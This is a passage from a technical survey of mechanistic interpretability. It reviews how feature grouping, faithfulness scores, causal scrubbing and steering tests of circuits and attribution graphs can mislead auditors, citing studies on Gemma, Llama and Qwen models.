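A reader of the diagrams couldn't tell these two graphs apart. But in the first, everything T gets from S enters through one feature, so disabling that feature cuts the connection. In the second, disabling either feature leaves the other one's connection intact.

The average can also make the diagram show a path that isn't in the graph. Suppose the two features are again unconnected, and S supplies 0.8 of the first one's input and none of the second's. The arrow is still 0.4. If only the second feature has an edge to the output, and the first feeds some other part of the graph, the diagram has an arrow from S to T and another from T to the output. A reader would naturally conclude that S affects the answer through T, but nothing from S reaches the output that way. This is less likely if the members of a group promote one another, as Ameisen and colleagues prefer,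 but the formula doesn't rule it out.

Averaging also hides differences in direction. Suppose S excites one member of T and inhibits the other, each with a share of 0.3 and equal weight. The average is 0 if the shares keep their signs and 0.3 if they don't, and a reader can't tell from either average that the two members respond in opposite ways.

### What the finished diagram leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues scored their pruned graphs but chose not to measure whether the diagrams drawn from them are sufficient to explain the behaviour, because the diagrams often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. A sufficiency test would give a diagram a lower score for these intentional omissions. They left the question of "how much (and what kind of) information is lost" to future work. One approach they suggest is to compare a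 family of similar prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them. They also didn't measure the coherence of their feature groups, and left readers to judge it.

Leaving features out is defensible in a diagram that illustrates one mechanism. It is a bigger problem for an audit, because someone who sees only the diagram can't tell whether a feature was left out because it was uninteresting or because nobody understood it.

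*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing measurement. Birardi and Paulo scored two diagrams of Gemma-2-2B's answer to "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one made by a person and the other by their own software. They treated every feature outside the boxes as an error.

| Diagram | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
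|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Made by software | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

By the replacement score, the features in the hand-made diagram's boxes leave 70% of the influence from prompt to output unaccounted for. Transcoder errors cause some of this loss. In an early run on the same prompt, the graph scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.72 for replacement before any grouping. If the hand-made diagram started from a similar graph, leaving features out lowered its replacement score by about 0.42, compared with 0.28 lost to transcoder errors.

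The automatic diagram scores higher, but it has 22 times as many features, with an average of 57 in each box. That is too many for most readers to check, so the higher scores don't make it a better explanation.

Both scores depend only on which features are in the diagram, so randomly shuffling the 458 features among the eight boxes would change neither. The scores therefore measure what a diagram loses by omitting features but not by merging them. The hand-made figures cover a single prompt on a small model.

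### Automatic grouping

Software applies the same rule to every graph, and others can inspect the rule. Three recent methods group features using very different information.

Patel and colleagues group features by their descriptions. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that don't help. The researchers instruct it to leave out grammatical features, features about the prompt's format, and groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. On graphs of around 585 features, it grouped about 208, roughly six times as many as human annotators did.

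These instructions keep diagrams short by leaving out the boring parts. But they could remove a feature that affects the answer for a reason unrelated to the prompt's apparent subject, and an auditor might want to see that kind of feature.

To compare the automatic groups with those in the 15 hand-annotated graphs, Patel and colleagues gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, only one of them from the group. The model picked the right feature 67% of the time for human groups and 93% for automatic ones. When the software was given only the 50 most influential features, its groups were closer in size to the human ones, and the model was right 81% of the time. It scored 22% on random groups, and guessing would give 10%. In a second test, the model had to pick out passages that activate the group's features, and it scored 82% for human groups and 83% for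 automatic ones.

The first test favours the automatic method because that method builds its groups from the same kind of descriptions the test uses. Human annotators can also look at edges and token positions, so they may have good reasons to group features with dissimilar descriptions. Neither test measures how the features in a group affect the answer.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The software found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two, and in the other the pruned graph contained none. On arithmetic, though, its labels were too coarse to show the separate paths that earlier work had found for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum. The method seems to work best when the step is a named thing, such as Texas,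 that appears in the text examples.

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave on new prompts. A language model writes four or five "probe" prompts structured like the original, and the software records where each feature is most active. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is active on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it is most active just before "capital", so the software labels it "say capital". Fixed thresholds determine which of four roles each feature has, such as representing a concept or promoting a word, and features with the same role and name form a group.

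The four roles are coarser than the clusters in the data. Birardi and Paulo applied three statistical methods to their measurements of about 8,000 features and got estimates of between 8 and 13 clusters. The same feature can also get different labels on different prompts. For questions about US state capitals, 7% of the features two graphs shared were in unrelated groups. For questions about books the figure was 40%, although the researchers suspect their software had trouble matching literary names.

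*ADAG* groups neurons by cause and effect. For each neuron, the software calculates how much every prompt token contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It compares two neurons on both lists, with a similarity between −1 and 1 for each, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects. If either is zero, so is the result. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other tends to suppress it, with an effect similarity of −0.3. An ordinary average would be 0.3, which might be enough to put them in the same group. The harmonic mean is 0.

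### Groups whose members have opposite effects

The problem in the Dallas example is common. *ADAG* often found neurons that responded to the same parts of a prompt but had opposite effects on the output. It tested several ways of sorting neurons active on questions about state capitals into 16 groups, and counted the pairs within each group whose effects were opposite for every likely next token. Standard clustering methods produced 14–20% opposed pairs, compared with 0.1% for the harmonic mean.

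The count is strict because it excludes any pair that matches on one possible answer, even if it conflicts on all the others. The groups are also not very distinct. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a typical neuron is about as close to another group as to its own, the chosen method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The boundaries between boxes are therefore partly arbitrary, even when few members directly oppose one another.

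The other two methods have no direct safeguard against mixed effects, since neither uses a feature's edges to form groups. Patel and colleagues tell the language model to keep features that suppress a concept apart from those that represent it, but this works only if the descriptions reveal the difference. Descriptions based on text examples mostly cover what activates a feature, but an auditor also needs to know what effect the feature then has.

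Human labels can have the same weakness. In *ADAG*, an expert described what activates each of eight hand-made groups in the Dallas circuit and how each group affects the output. Language models then tried to predict the groups' measured values from these descriptions. The average correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.78 for what activates a group but only 0.65 for its effects. Descriptions written by a language model scored 0.77 and 0.81, though the software had kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

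A group can be coherent and still have the wrong label. Birardi and Paulo amplified Gemma's Kansas features on a question about Vermont, trying to make the model answer Topeka, the capital of Kansas. It answered Hutchinson, another city in Kansas. The features seemed to represent Kansas cities in general rather than Topeka, which a reader couldn't tell from a box labeled "Kansas".

### What steering a whole group can confirm

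Researchers usually check a diagram by steering, which means changing the activity of every feature in a box, as in the tests of the acronym diagram. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they steer, as they do when they compute the graph. An edge between two features then represents the same linear effect that the experiment measures, so a direct effect is almost certain to appear. Indirect effects are more informative. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but it may not weaken C.

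Their tests are also coarse, as they acknowledge. They usually steer a whole box, check only the direction of the effect, and choose the layer where the effect is strongest. They report the total activity of each affected box. If that total falls by half, every feature in the box may have lost half its activity, or half the features may have switched off while the rest stayed the same.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives 95 for 36 + 59. In one such test, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the answer became 98, as if the last digit had come from 9 + 9. This supports the diagram's separate path for the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91, so the diagram correctly identified which digit would change but not its new value.

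For the Dallas question, the *ADAG* software formed 64 groups across the whole set of prompts, and switching off most of them had little effect on the top answers. A weak effect could mean that a group doesn't matter, that other groups compensate for it, or that its members' effects cancel out.

A strong effect can also be misleading. *ADAG* studied a prompt in which a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five. A language model judged 28% of the unsteered responses harmful. The table shows the rate after switching off or doubling each of five groups, with 50 responses per setting.

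| Automatic label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the first group made harmful advice much more common, as expected from its label. Two of the five groups had the opposite effect to the one their labels imply. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. The researchers think that another group, "urgent medication reminders", is responsible for following instructions in general, despite its label.

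One likely reason for the mismatch is that the labels describe effects on only the first token of the response, which is all the software traced, while the steering changed the neurons at every position. The evidence for "medication safety deflection" also conflicts. Across 150 variants of the prompt, the advice tended to be less harmful when the group was more influential, as the label implies. An auditor who had only this correlation would reach a different conclusion about the group's role than one who had only the steering result.

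Suppressing a group is an especially weak test of its label. Birardi and Paulo used questions about state capitals, books, products and paintings. They suppressed the features for one entity while amplifying those for another, and compared this with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Depending on the subject, the labelled sets eliminated the original answer in 38–93% of cases and the random sets in 74–88%. The random sets eliminated it more often on three of the four subjects. These interventions involved dozens or hundreds of features and strong steering, so a random set of five or six features would probably do less damage. Still, if an answer disappears when a group is suppressed, that is poor evidence that the group has the right label unless the researcher has also tried a random set of the same size.

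Making the model give a particular new answer is much harder. Birardi and Paulo took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and amplifying those from the Dallas diagram. The hand-made groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40. Unlabeled sets of the most influential features succeeded for six at most.

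The labelled groups had an advantage in the comparison with influential features, because the researchers tried seven combinations of the groups for each state and counted the best. But when they shuffled the labels among the hand-made diagram's features and tried the same seven combinations, none of the 49 answers changed to "Austin". This control is stronger evidence for the labels than the earlier comparison, because it changes only how the features are grouped.

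Success also depended on which groups the researchers steered. Across all pairs of states, amplifying and suppressing the state and capital groups together changed the answer as intended in 44% of cases. Adding the city group reduced this to 32%, even though cities are part of the question. When the researchers chose the best combination of groups and steering strength for each pair, the rate rose to 73%.

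A successful swap doesn't show that every feature in a box belongs there. In the Austin test, swaps using the hand-made groups amplified an average of four features per attempt, while those using the automatic groups amplified about 97, with almost the same success. Most of those 97 features may contribute little to the result, and steering them all together can't show which ones matter.

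## What each faithfulness score can and cannot detect

Steering an individual box checks only a few arrows in one diagram. To compare circuits, or to decide how far to prune one, researchers need a score they can calculate over many prompts. Several exist, and a circuit can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Switching off everything outside the circuit

Most scores for task circuits start from a margin, which is the model's score for the right next word minus its score for a wrong one. A researcher measures the margin three times: in the full model, with everything ablated, and with only the circuit left intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines normalised faithfulness as

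faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

with the top and the bottom each averaged over a set of prompts. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, or 100%. One that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

The score can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4 points, the fully ablated model has no preference, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 5. The circuit's faithfulness is (5 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 125%. It does the task better than the full model, which suggests that the parts left out of the circuit lowered the model's preference for "Mary". A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 3 would score 75% and be just as far from the full model, but anyone who assumes that higher is better will choose the 125% circuit, even though it omits those parts.

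Researchers often calculate faithfulness at several circuit sizes and then summarise the curve. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common summaries, the area under the curve and the area between the curve and 100%. The second measures fidelity better because scores above and below 100% can cancel out in the first. For example, if faithfulness is 75% at half the sizes and 125% at the other half, the first summary averages 100%, while the second shows an average gap of 25 points.

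A margin covers only two words. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all of them:

KL = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the full model's probability for word w, q(w) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over every word. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, while the circuit gives "Mary" 0.4, "John" 0.1 and "the" 0.5. "Mary" is still four times as likely as "John", so the margin hasn't changed and faithfulness is 100%. But the circuit's most likely word is now "the", and the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 2 = 0.69. KL divergence also treats overshooting as an error. Its drawback is that it has no fixed upper limit, so a value of 0.69 is hard to interpret without another circuit to compare it with.

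Both scores depend only on the output, so a circuit that reaches the model's answers by a different method can still get full marks.

### Removing the circuit instead

Normalised faithfulness and KL divergence, used this way, test whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. A circuit is necessary if removing it, while leaving the rest of the model running, degrades the behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* measures necessity with a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the same test but scores how much of the behaviour remains, so a perfect circuit gets 0. This score is called completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

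A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour but hardly necessary if other parts of the model can replace it. Suppose a circuit reproduces the full margin of 4 by itself, so its faithfulness is 100%. When a researcher removes it, other parts take over and the margin drops only to 3, so the kill score is (4 − 3) / 4 = 25%. Disabling this circuit would mostly fail to stop the behaviour, and a researcher could not tell this from the faithfulness score.

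A small set of edges can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large and spread out. A diagram of those 20 edges would be easy to read, but it would show only part of what produces the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

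A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned minimality and similar criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. It found that removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model. A minimality test checks only for surplus parts, so it can't detect missing ones. It can even encourage removing backups, because a circuit with two interchangeable routes isn't minimal.

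### Testing what a part is supposed to represent

A circuit can pass all of these tests even if every node has the wrong label. Causal scrubbing, the strict test that Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass, is one of the few methods that test the labels. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes swapping internal activity between prompts wherever the explanation implies that behaviour shouldn't change.

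Suppose a researcher labels an attention head "John is the repeated name". Here are two sentences in which that is true:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for"

If the label is right, the head's output on the second sentence should work equally well in the first. But suppose the head really represents whether the repeated name came first or second. The swapped output then marks the second name as the repeated one. In the first sentence that name is "Mary", so the model avoids "Mary" and answers "John". An ordinary faithfulness test would miss this mistake because it leaves the head's output unchanged and never uses the label.

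*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes causal scrubbing as a test of what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. The test is less strict when the explanation is vague. If the label were "something about this sentence", no other sentence would count as equivalent, so there would be nothing to swap and the label would pass. The full method also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

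### One circuit, many scores

Even simple faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. The best-known demonstration dates from 2024, when Miller and colleagues re-examined the hand-made circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. They had ablated whole attention heads, replaced them with averages, and taken into account the token positions at which each head was supposed to matter. Miller's team varied these choices and several others:

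| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first row is the most problematic for the original result. The discoverers described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and the test closest to that claim gives a score above 100%.

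The choice in the last row can change the score considerably, as an invented example shows. On one prompt, the full model's margin is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On another, they are 0.5 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%.

Scores also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% may therefore combine scores far above 100% with scores far below it. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

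These choices can determine which circuit is correct. One of the tiny transformers built to run a known program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so a circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched for circuits with resampling, which explains why their method seemed to do badly. When Miller's team used the same ablation for the search and for the definition of the true circuit, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly. An edge missing from a circuit may therefore be an error, or it may just not matter under the ablation used.

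A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether the test keeps whole nodes or only selected edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The paper tested each circuit twice. The strict test kept only the edges the search had selected. The looser test, which is closer to how most studies evaluate circuits, kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Diagrams normally show only the selected edges, so a score from the looser test measures a much larger circuit than the one an auditor sees.

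### When the worse circuit scores higher

If changing the test raised or lowered every circuit's score together, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores lead researchers to choose the right circuit.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first was its faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence under the ablation being studied. The second, Q, was how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts, always with resampling. For the task about war years, any year after the first one counted. They compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower Q.

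In the first experiment, the researchers did not search for circuits but took published ones for four tasks in pretrained language models and replaced between one part and three-quarters of the parts with others from the same model. With resampling, faithfulness scores misranked 4–8% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. With zero ablation, they misranked 53% of the pairs on the war-years task, about as many as random guessing would. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit matched the target behaviour 26 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

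The second experiment used circuits that four search methods had actually found for these tasks. The table gives the results with resampling.

| Search method | Pairs in which the worse circuit was preferred | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (a trained mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

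The error rates are high, but most of the mistakes are between circuits that behave almost equally well, so relying on the score usually loses only a point or two. Zero ablation did more damage, misranking 43% of pairs for the trained masks, with an average loss of 12 points. With resampling, the overall error rate was 16–18% whether the score used KL divergence, a margin or a difference in probabilities.

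Some misranking is unavoidable because the two scores measure different things. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can flip the answer, but when one word is well ahead, a much larger change can leave the answer the same. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that misranking has another cause, which they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still take input from the parts outside it, so ablating the outside parts changes that input.

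For example, suppose a component in the circuit switches on when its input reaches 3. On the original sentence, it gets 2 from the rest of the circuit and 1.5 from outside, so it is on. Resampling replaces the outside input with 0.5 from another sentence, which lowers the total to 2.5 and switches the component off. An equally large circuit built around a less sensitive component would now score better, even if the model normally relies on the first component.

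To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the circuits' Q differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they chose one set of connections and restored the original values of those that had been ablated in each circuit, without changing the circuits themselves. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set that reversed the wrong ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections in all.

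This is good evidence that context contributes to the errors, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Checking them on new prompts reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Restoring signals isn't a better way to score circuits because, as Geng and colleagues point out, the restored values may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed alone.

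The yardstick, Q, is itself an ablation test. It runs the circuit with everything else resampled, so any distortion from resampling affects it too. In its favour, the known circuits of ten specially constructed models scored between 97% and 100% on Q, and scores generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit. But a circuit with a higher Q is only better at reproducing answers under resampling, and may not be closer to the steps the model takes.

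### A refusal circuit that turned towards compliance

CircuitKIT is a software library that runs several tests on the same circuit, so disagreements between them are easy to see. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and then tests the circuit with two kinds of ablation. Soft patching gives the parts outside the circuit the values they have on a matching harmless request, while hard ablation sets their outputs to zero.

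Under soft patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap in refusal score between harmful and harmless requests. Under hard ablation it scored −261%, meaning that its refusal score on harmful requests was well below the full model's score on harmless ones. The ablated model therefore leaned towards complying. Some researchers clip faithfulness scores to between 0 and 100%, which would have changed this score to 0% and hidden the reversal.

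In soft patching, the parts outside the circuit still contribute what a normal conversation needs, such as grammar and chat formatting, so the 85% means that the circuit carries most of the difference between the two kinds of request. Hard ablation tests whether the circuit can refuse without that support, and it can't. But the reversal doesn't prove that the model has a hidden tendency to comply, because the circuit kept 256 of the model's 364 attention heads and MLPs, and zeroing the other 108 puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. The refusal score is also only a rough two-way measure. An auditor can safely conclude that finding the parts that distinguish harmful requests doesn't guarantee that refusal will survive changes to the rest of the model.

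Hard and soft tests gave different results on harmless tasks too. Seth and colleagues searched six families of models for circuits that perform the John and Mary task and the war-years task. All twelve circuits scored between 91% and 100% with soft patching, but between 24% and 100% with hard ablation. Even high scores on both tests don't identify a single mechanism. In a separate comparison of search methods on GPT-2, one method's circuit scored 89% on the soft test and 100% on the hard one, but its most important parts included none of the attention heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand.

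If a faithfulness score identifies the parts a model needs, it should predict how well the model performs after the other parts are deleted. To test this, the researchers ranked the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with ten methods, permanently removed the lowest-ranked 30%, and tested the model on yes-or-no reading questions. Methods with higher faithfulness under soft patching tended to retain less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. EAP-IG, whose circuits do very well under patching, kept 57% of the original accuracy, only slightly more than the 52% kept when parts were removed at random, while IBCircuit, another circuit method, kept 99%.

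The correlation of −0.78 shows that a soft patching score can't be relied on to forecast the effects of deletion. It comes from one model and one task, and the sign changed on other tasks, so it doesn't show that faithful circuits are generally worse guides to pruning. When the researchers instead stored some parts at lower numerical precision, the accuracy retained had a correlation of 0.73 with hard-ablation faithfulness and 0.23 with soft-patching faithfulness. With only nine methods, 0.23 is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that setting parts to zero resembles the damage from low precision more than swapping in values from another prompt does. If they are right, auditors should choose the ablation most like the change they are considering.

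### Disturbing the model to test an attribution graph

These scores are less useful for attribution graphs, in which error nodes guarantee the right output before pruning. The replacement and completeness scores don't test whether the original model takes the steps shown in the graph. To check this, researchers disturb the model and compare the effects with the graph. They have to use the original model because, as Mazur and colleagues explain, the graph comes from the replacement model, so an experiment on the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition.

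Ameisen and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. The first produced the Spearman correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists, so a graph with every effect ten times too large could score a perfect 1. So could a graph that showed excitation as suppression, because the test did not compare signs. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on 86 target features in their image model and reported comparable results.

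The second test covered the whole replacement model, including its error terms. The researchers made the same change to both models, subtracted each model's undisturbed activity, and compared the remaining effects at every later layer. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the true effect. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, this ratio can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the replacement model's effect, so nearly all of the error at this layer comes from the difference in direction.

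The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model rescales its residual stream at each layer, while the replacement model keeps the rescaling factors fixed. Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction. Their errors in size started smaller but grew slightly faster with the largest dictionaries.

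Short connections in the graph are therefore more trustworthy for an auditor than long ones. The researchers say the decay seems inconsistent with how often their steering experiments work. This may be partly because the steering tests were coarser and so much easier to pass.

Neither test can detect a mistake about attention, because the researchers held attention patterns fixed in the original model too. Even if a change would normally have made a head attend to different positions, it could not do so in these tests.

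### Why some steering results can hardly fail

Direct effects are almost certain to appear in steering experiments. Suppose feature A has an activity of 4 and connects to feature B with a weight of 0.5, so the graph shows an edge of 4 × 0.5 = 2. When a researcher suppresses A by subtracting A's contribution from the residual stream, B's input falls by the same amount. This would happen with any two directions that have this geometric relationship, whether or not either one functions as a unit in the model.

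Where the intervention stops determines how certain the result is. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues choose a final layer for each experiment. They compute what every MLP up to that layer should output with the feature changed, then force the MLPs to output those values. Later layers run normally. The direct effect on B is guaranteed if the final layer is the one where B reads its input, but if the intervention stops earlier, the model's own MLPs can respond to the change before B is reached.

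Forcing the MLPs also hides indirect effects. If the feature is in layer 1 and the intervention runs to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 will change, but the forced values at layers 4 and 5 will overwrite at least some of the effects of that change. So only the results in layers after the intervention really test the graph.

The small XOR network from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how such an experiment could confirm a wrong graph. In the real network, the second layer computes the answer i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) from the first layer's outputs, whereas the CLT's features write to both layers at once. Take an input where e, g and i are all 1, and where a single CLT feature writes all three values. Now imagine suppressing that feature in two different ways:

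- **Through both layers.** The experiment forces e, g and i to 0. The graph has an arrow from the feature straight to the answer, so the prediction seems to be confirmed.
- **In the first layer only.** The experiment forces only e and g to 0, and the real second layer computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The graph has no arrow from e or g to the answer, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

The second version exposes the mistake and the first can't, although both use the same feature and the same input.

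This also makes the correlation of 0.72 harder to interpret. In that test, each intervention covered three layers, starting with the feature's own. Features that read from the stream within those layers would have agreed with the graph almost automatically. The correlation combines them with more distant features, whose agreement was not assured. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative that preserves knock-on effects by recalculating the features at each layer. But it has to convert repeatedly between features and model activity, and errors can build up with each conversion.

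### Which losses each score registers

A simplified graph can go wrong in at least five ways. It can lack parts that affect the answer, show steps the model doesn't take, omit backup routes, put features with different roles in one box, or give a box the wrong label. The table compares the scores on all five. It leaves out minimality because that score tests for unnecessary parts in a circuit.

Several entries are conditional. When a test removes parts with opposite effects together, those effects can cancel out. Adversarial ablation is designed to prevent this. Suppressing a group can reveal a backup if the answer stays the same, and can be evidence against the group's label if the effect is the opposite of what the label implies.

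| Score | Missing parts | Wrong steps | Lost redundancy | Bad grouping | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised faithfulness | Yes, unless effects cancel or fall on other words | No | No | No | No |
| KL divergence | Yes, unless effects cancel | No | No | No | No |
| Necessity ("kill") | Only parts that can take over | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial ablation | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
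| Causal scrubbing | Yes, unless effects cancel | If the explanation specifies the steps | No | Partly | Yes, if they are specific |
| Replacement and completeness scores | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Influence compared with single-feature ablation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Disturbing the whole replacement model | Only what the transcoder missed | Yes, except in attention | Partly | No | No |
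| Steering a whole group | No | Only beyond the forced layers | Partly | Partly | Partly |

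## Whether different simplifications lead auditors to different conclusions

Two graphs of the same behaviour can both score well and still suggest different explanations, and an auditor usually sees only one of them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers extract several circuits and compare them by computer. There is much less evidence about how people interpret the graphs when they use them to judge a model.

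### Two models that seem to share a circuit

An auditor might want to know whether two versions of a model work the same way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) tests how much the answer depends on the choice of graph and the method of comparison.

They wanted a task whose structure they knew in advance, so they generated short problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one of the simplest tasks, the model has a proof of p and a proof of q and must prove "p and q". A harder task gives it the same two proofs and asks for "(p and q) or r". The model has no proof of r, so it must choose the left side of the "or" and then combine the proofs of p and q. Four tasks use a single rule and five combine rules. Random names and irrelevant premises make it harder for the model to memorise fixed strings.

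Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters on these problems. Some were ordinary dense models, while others had between 25% and 90% of their weights fixed at zero. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they extracted three kinds of graph:

- **The core circuit** contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons. A trained mask picks the ones that preserve the right answer when everything else is off.
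- **The extended support graph** uses the same kind of mask but also covers the parts that read from the residual stream, write to it and determine where heads attend.
- **The fixed-loss pruning graph** covers this wider set too. It ranks the parts and keeps the smallest tested number that stays within a set loss.

An attention head determines where to attend by matching a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at each position it might attend to. The two wider graphs can each show the query and key as separate nodes or merge them into one. In a merged graph, a reader can see that an earlier part of the model affects where the head attends, but not whether it acts through the query or the key.

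Sheng and Fu mainly compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of different items across both sets. Two lists of ten with eight items in common score 8/12, or 0.67.

Sheng and Fu first listed the ten attention heads in each model with the most selected connections running through them. Many heads had the same number of connections, so the overlap between the lists depended on how ties were broken. The software broke them by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. This gave an average overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the models share most of their circuit. When Sheng and Fu used the same graphs and scores but broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

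They also compared connections, grouped by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether those parts also appear in the single-rule circuits. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random choices weighted by score.

| Basis of comparison | Overlap | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | The models share a circuit |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | They share almost nothing |
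| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | They are about as similar as chance would make them |

None of this proves that the two models work differently. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so separately trained models could do the same job with differently numbered heads. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same rough path, from an early read through a selector to a late attention write, but used different parts. An auditor who compared only simplified diagrams of that path would conclude that both models used the same mechanism.

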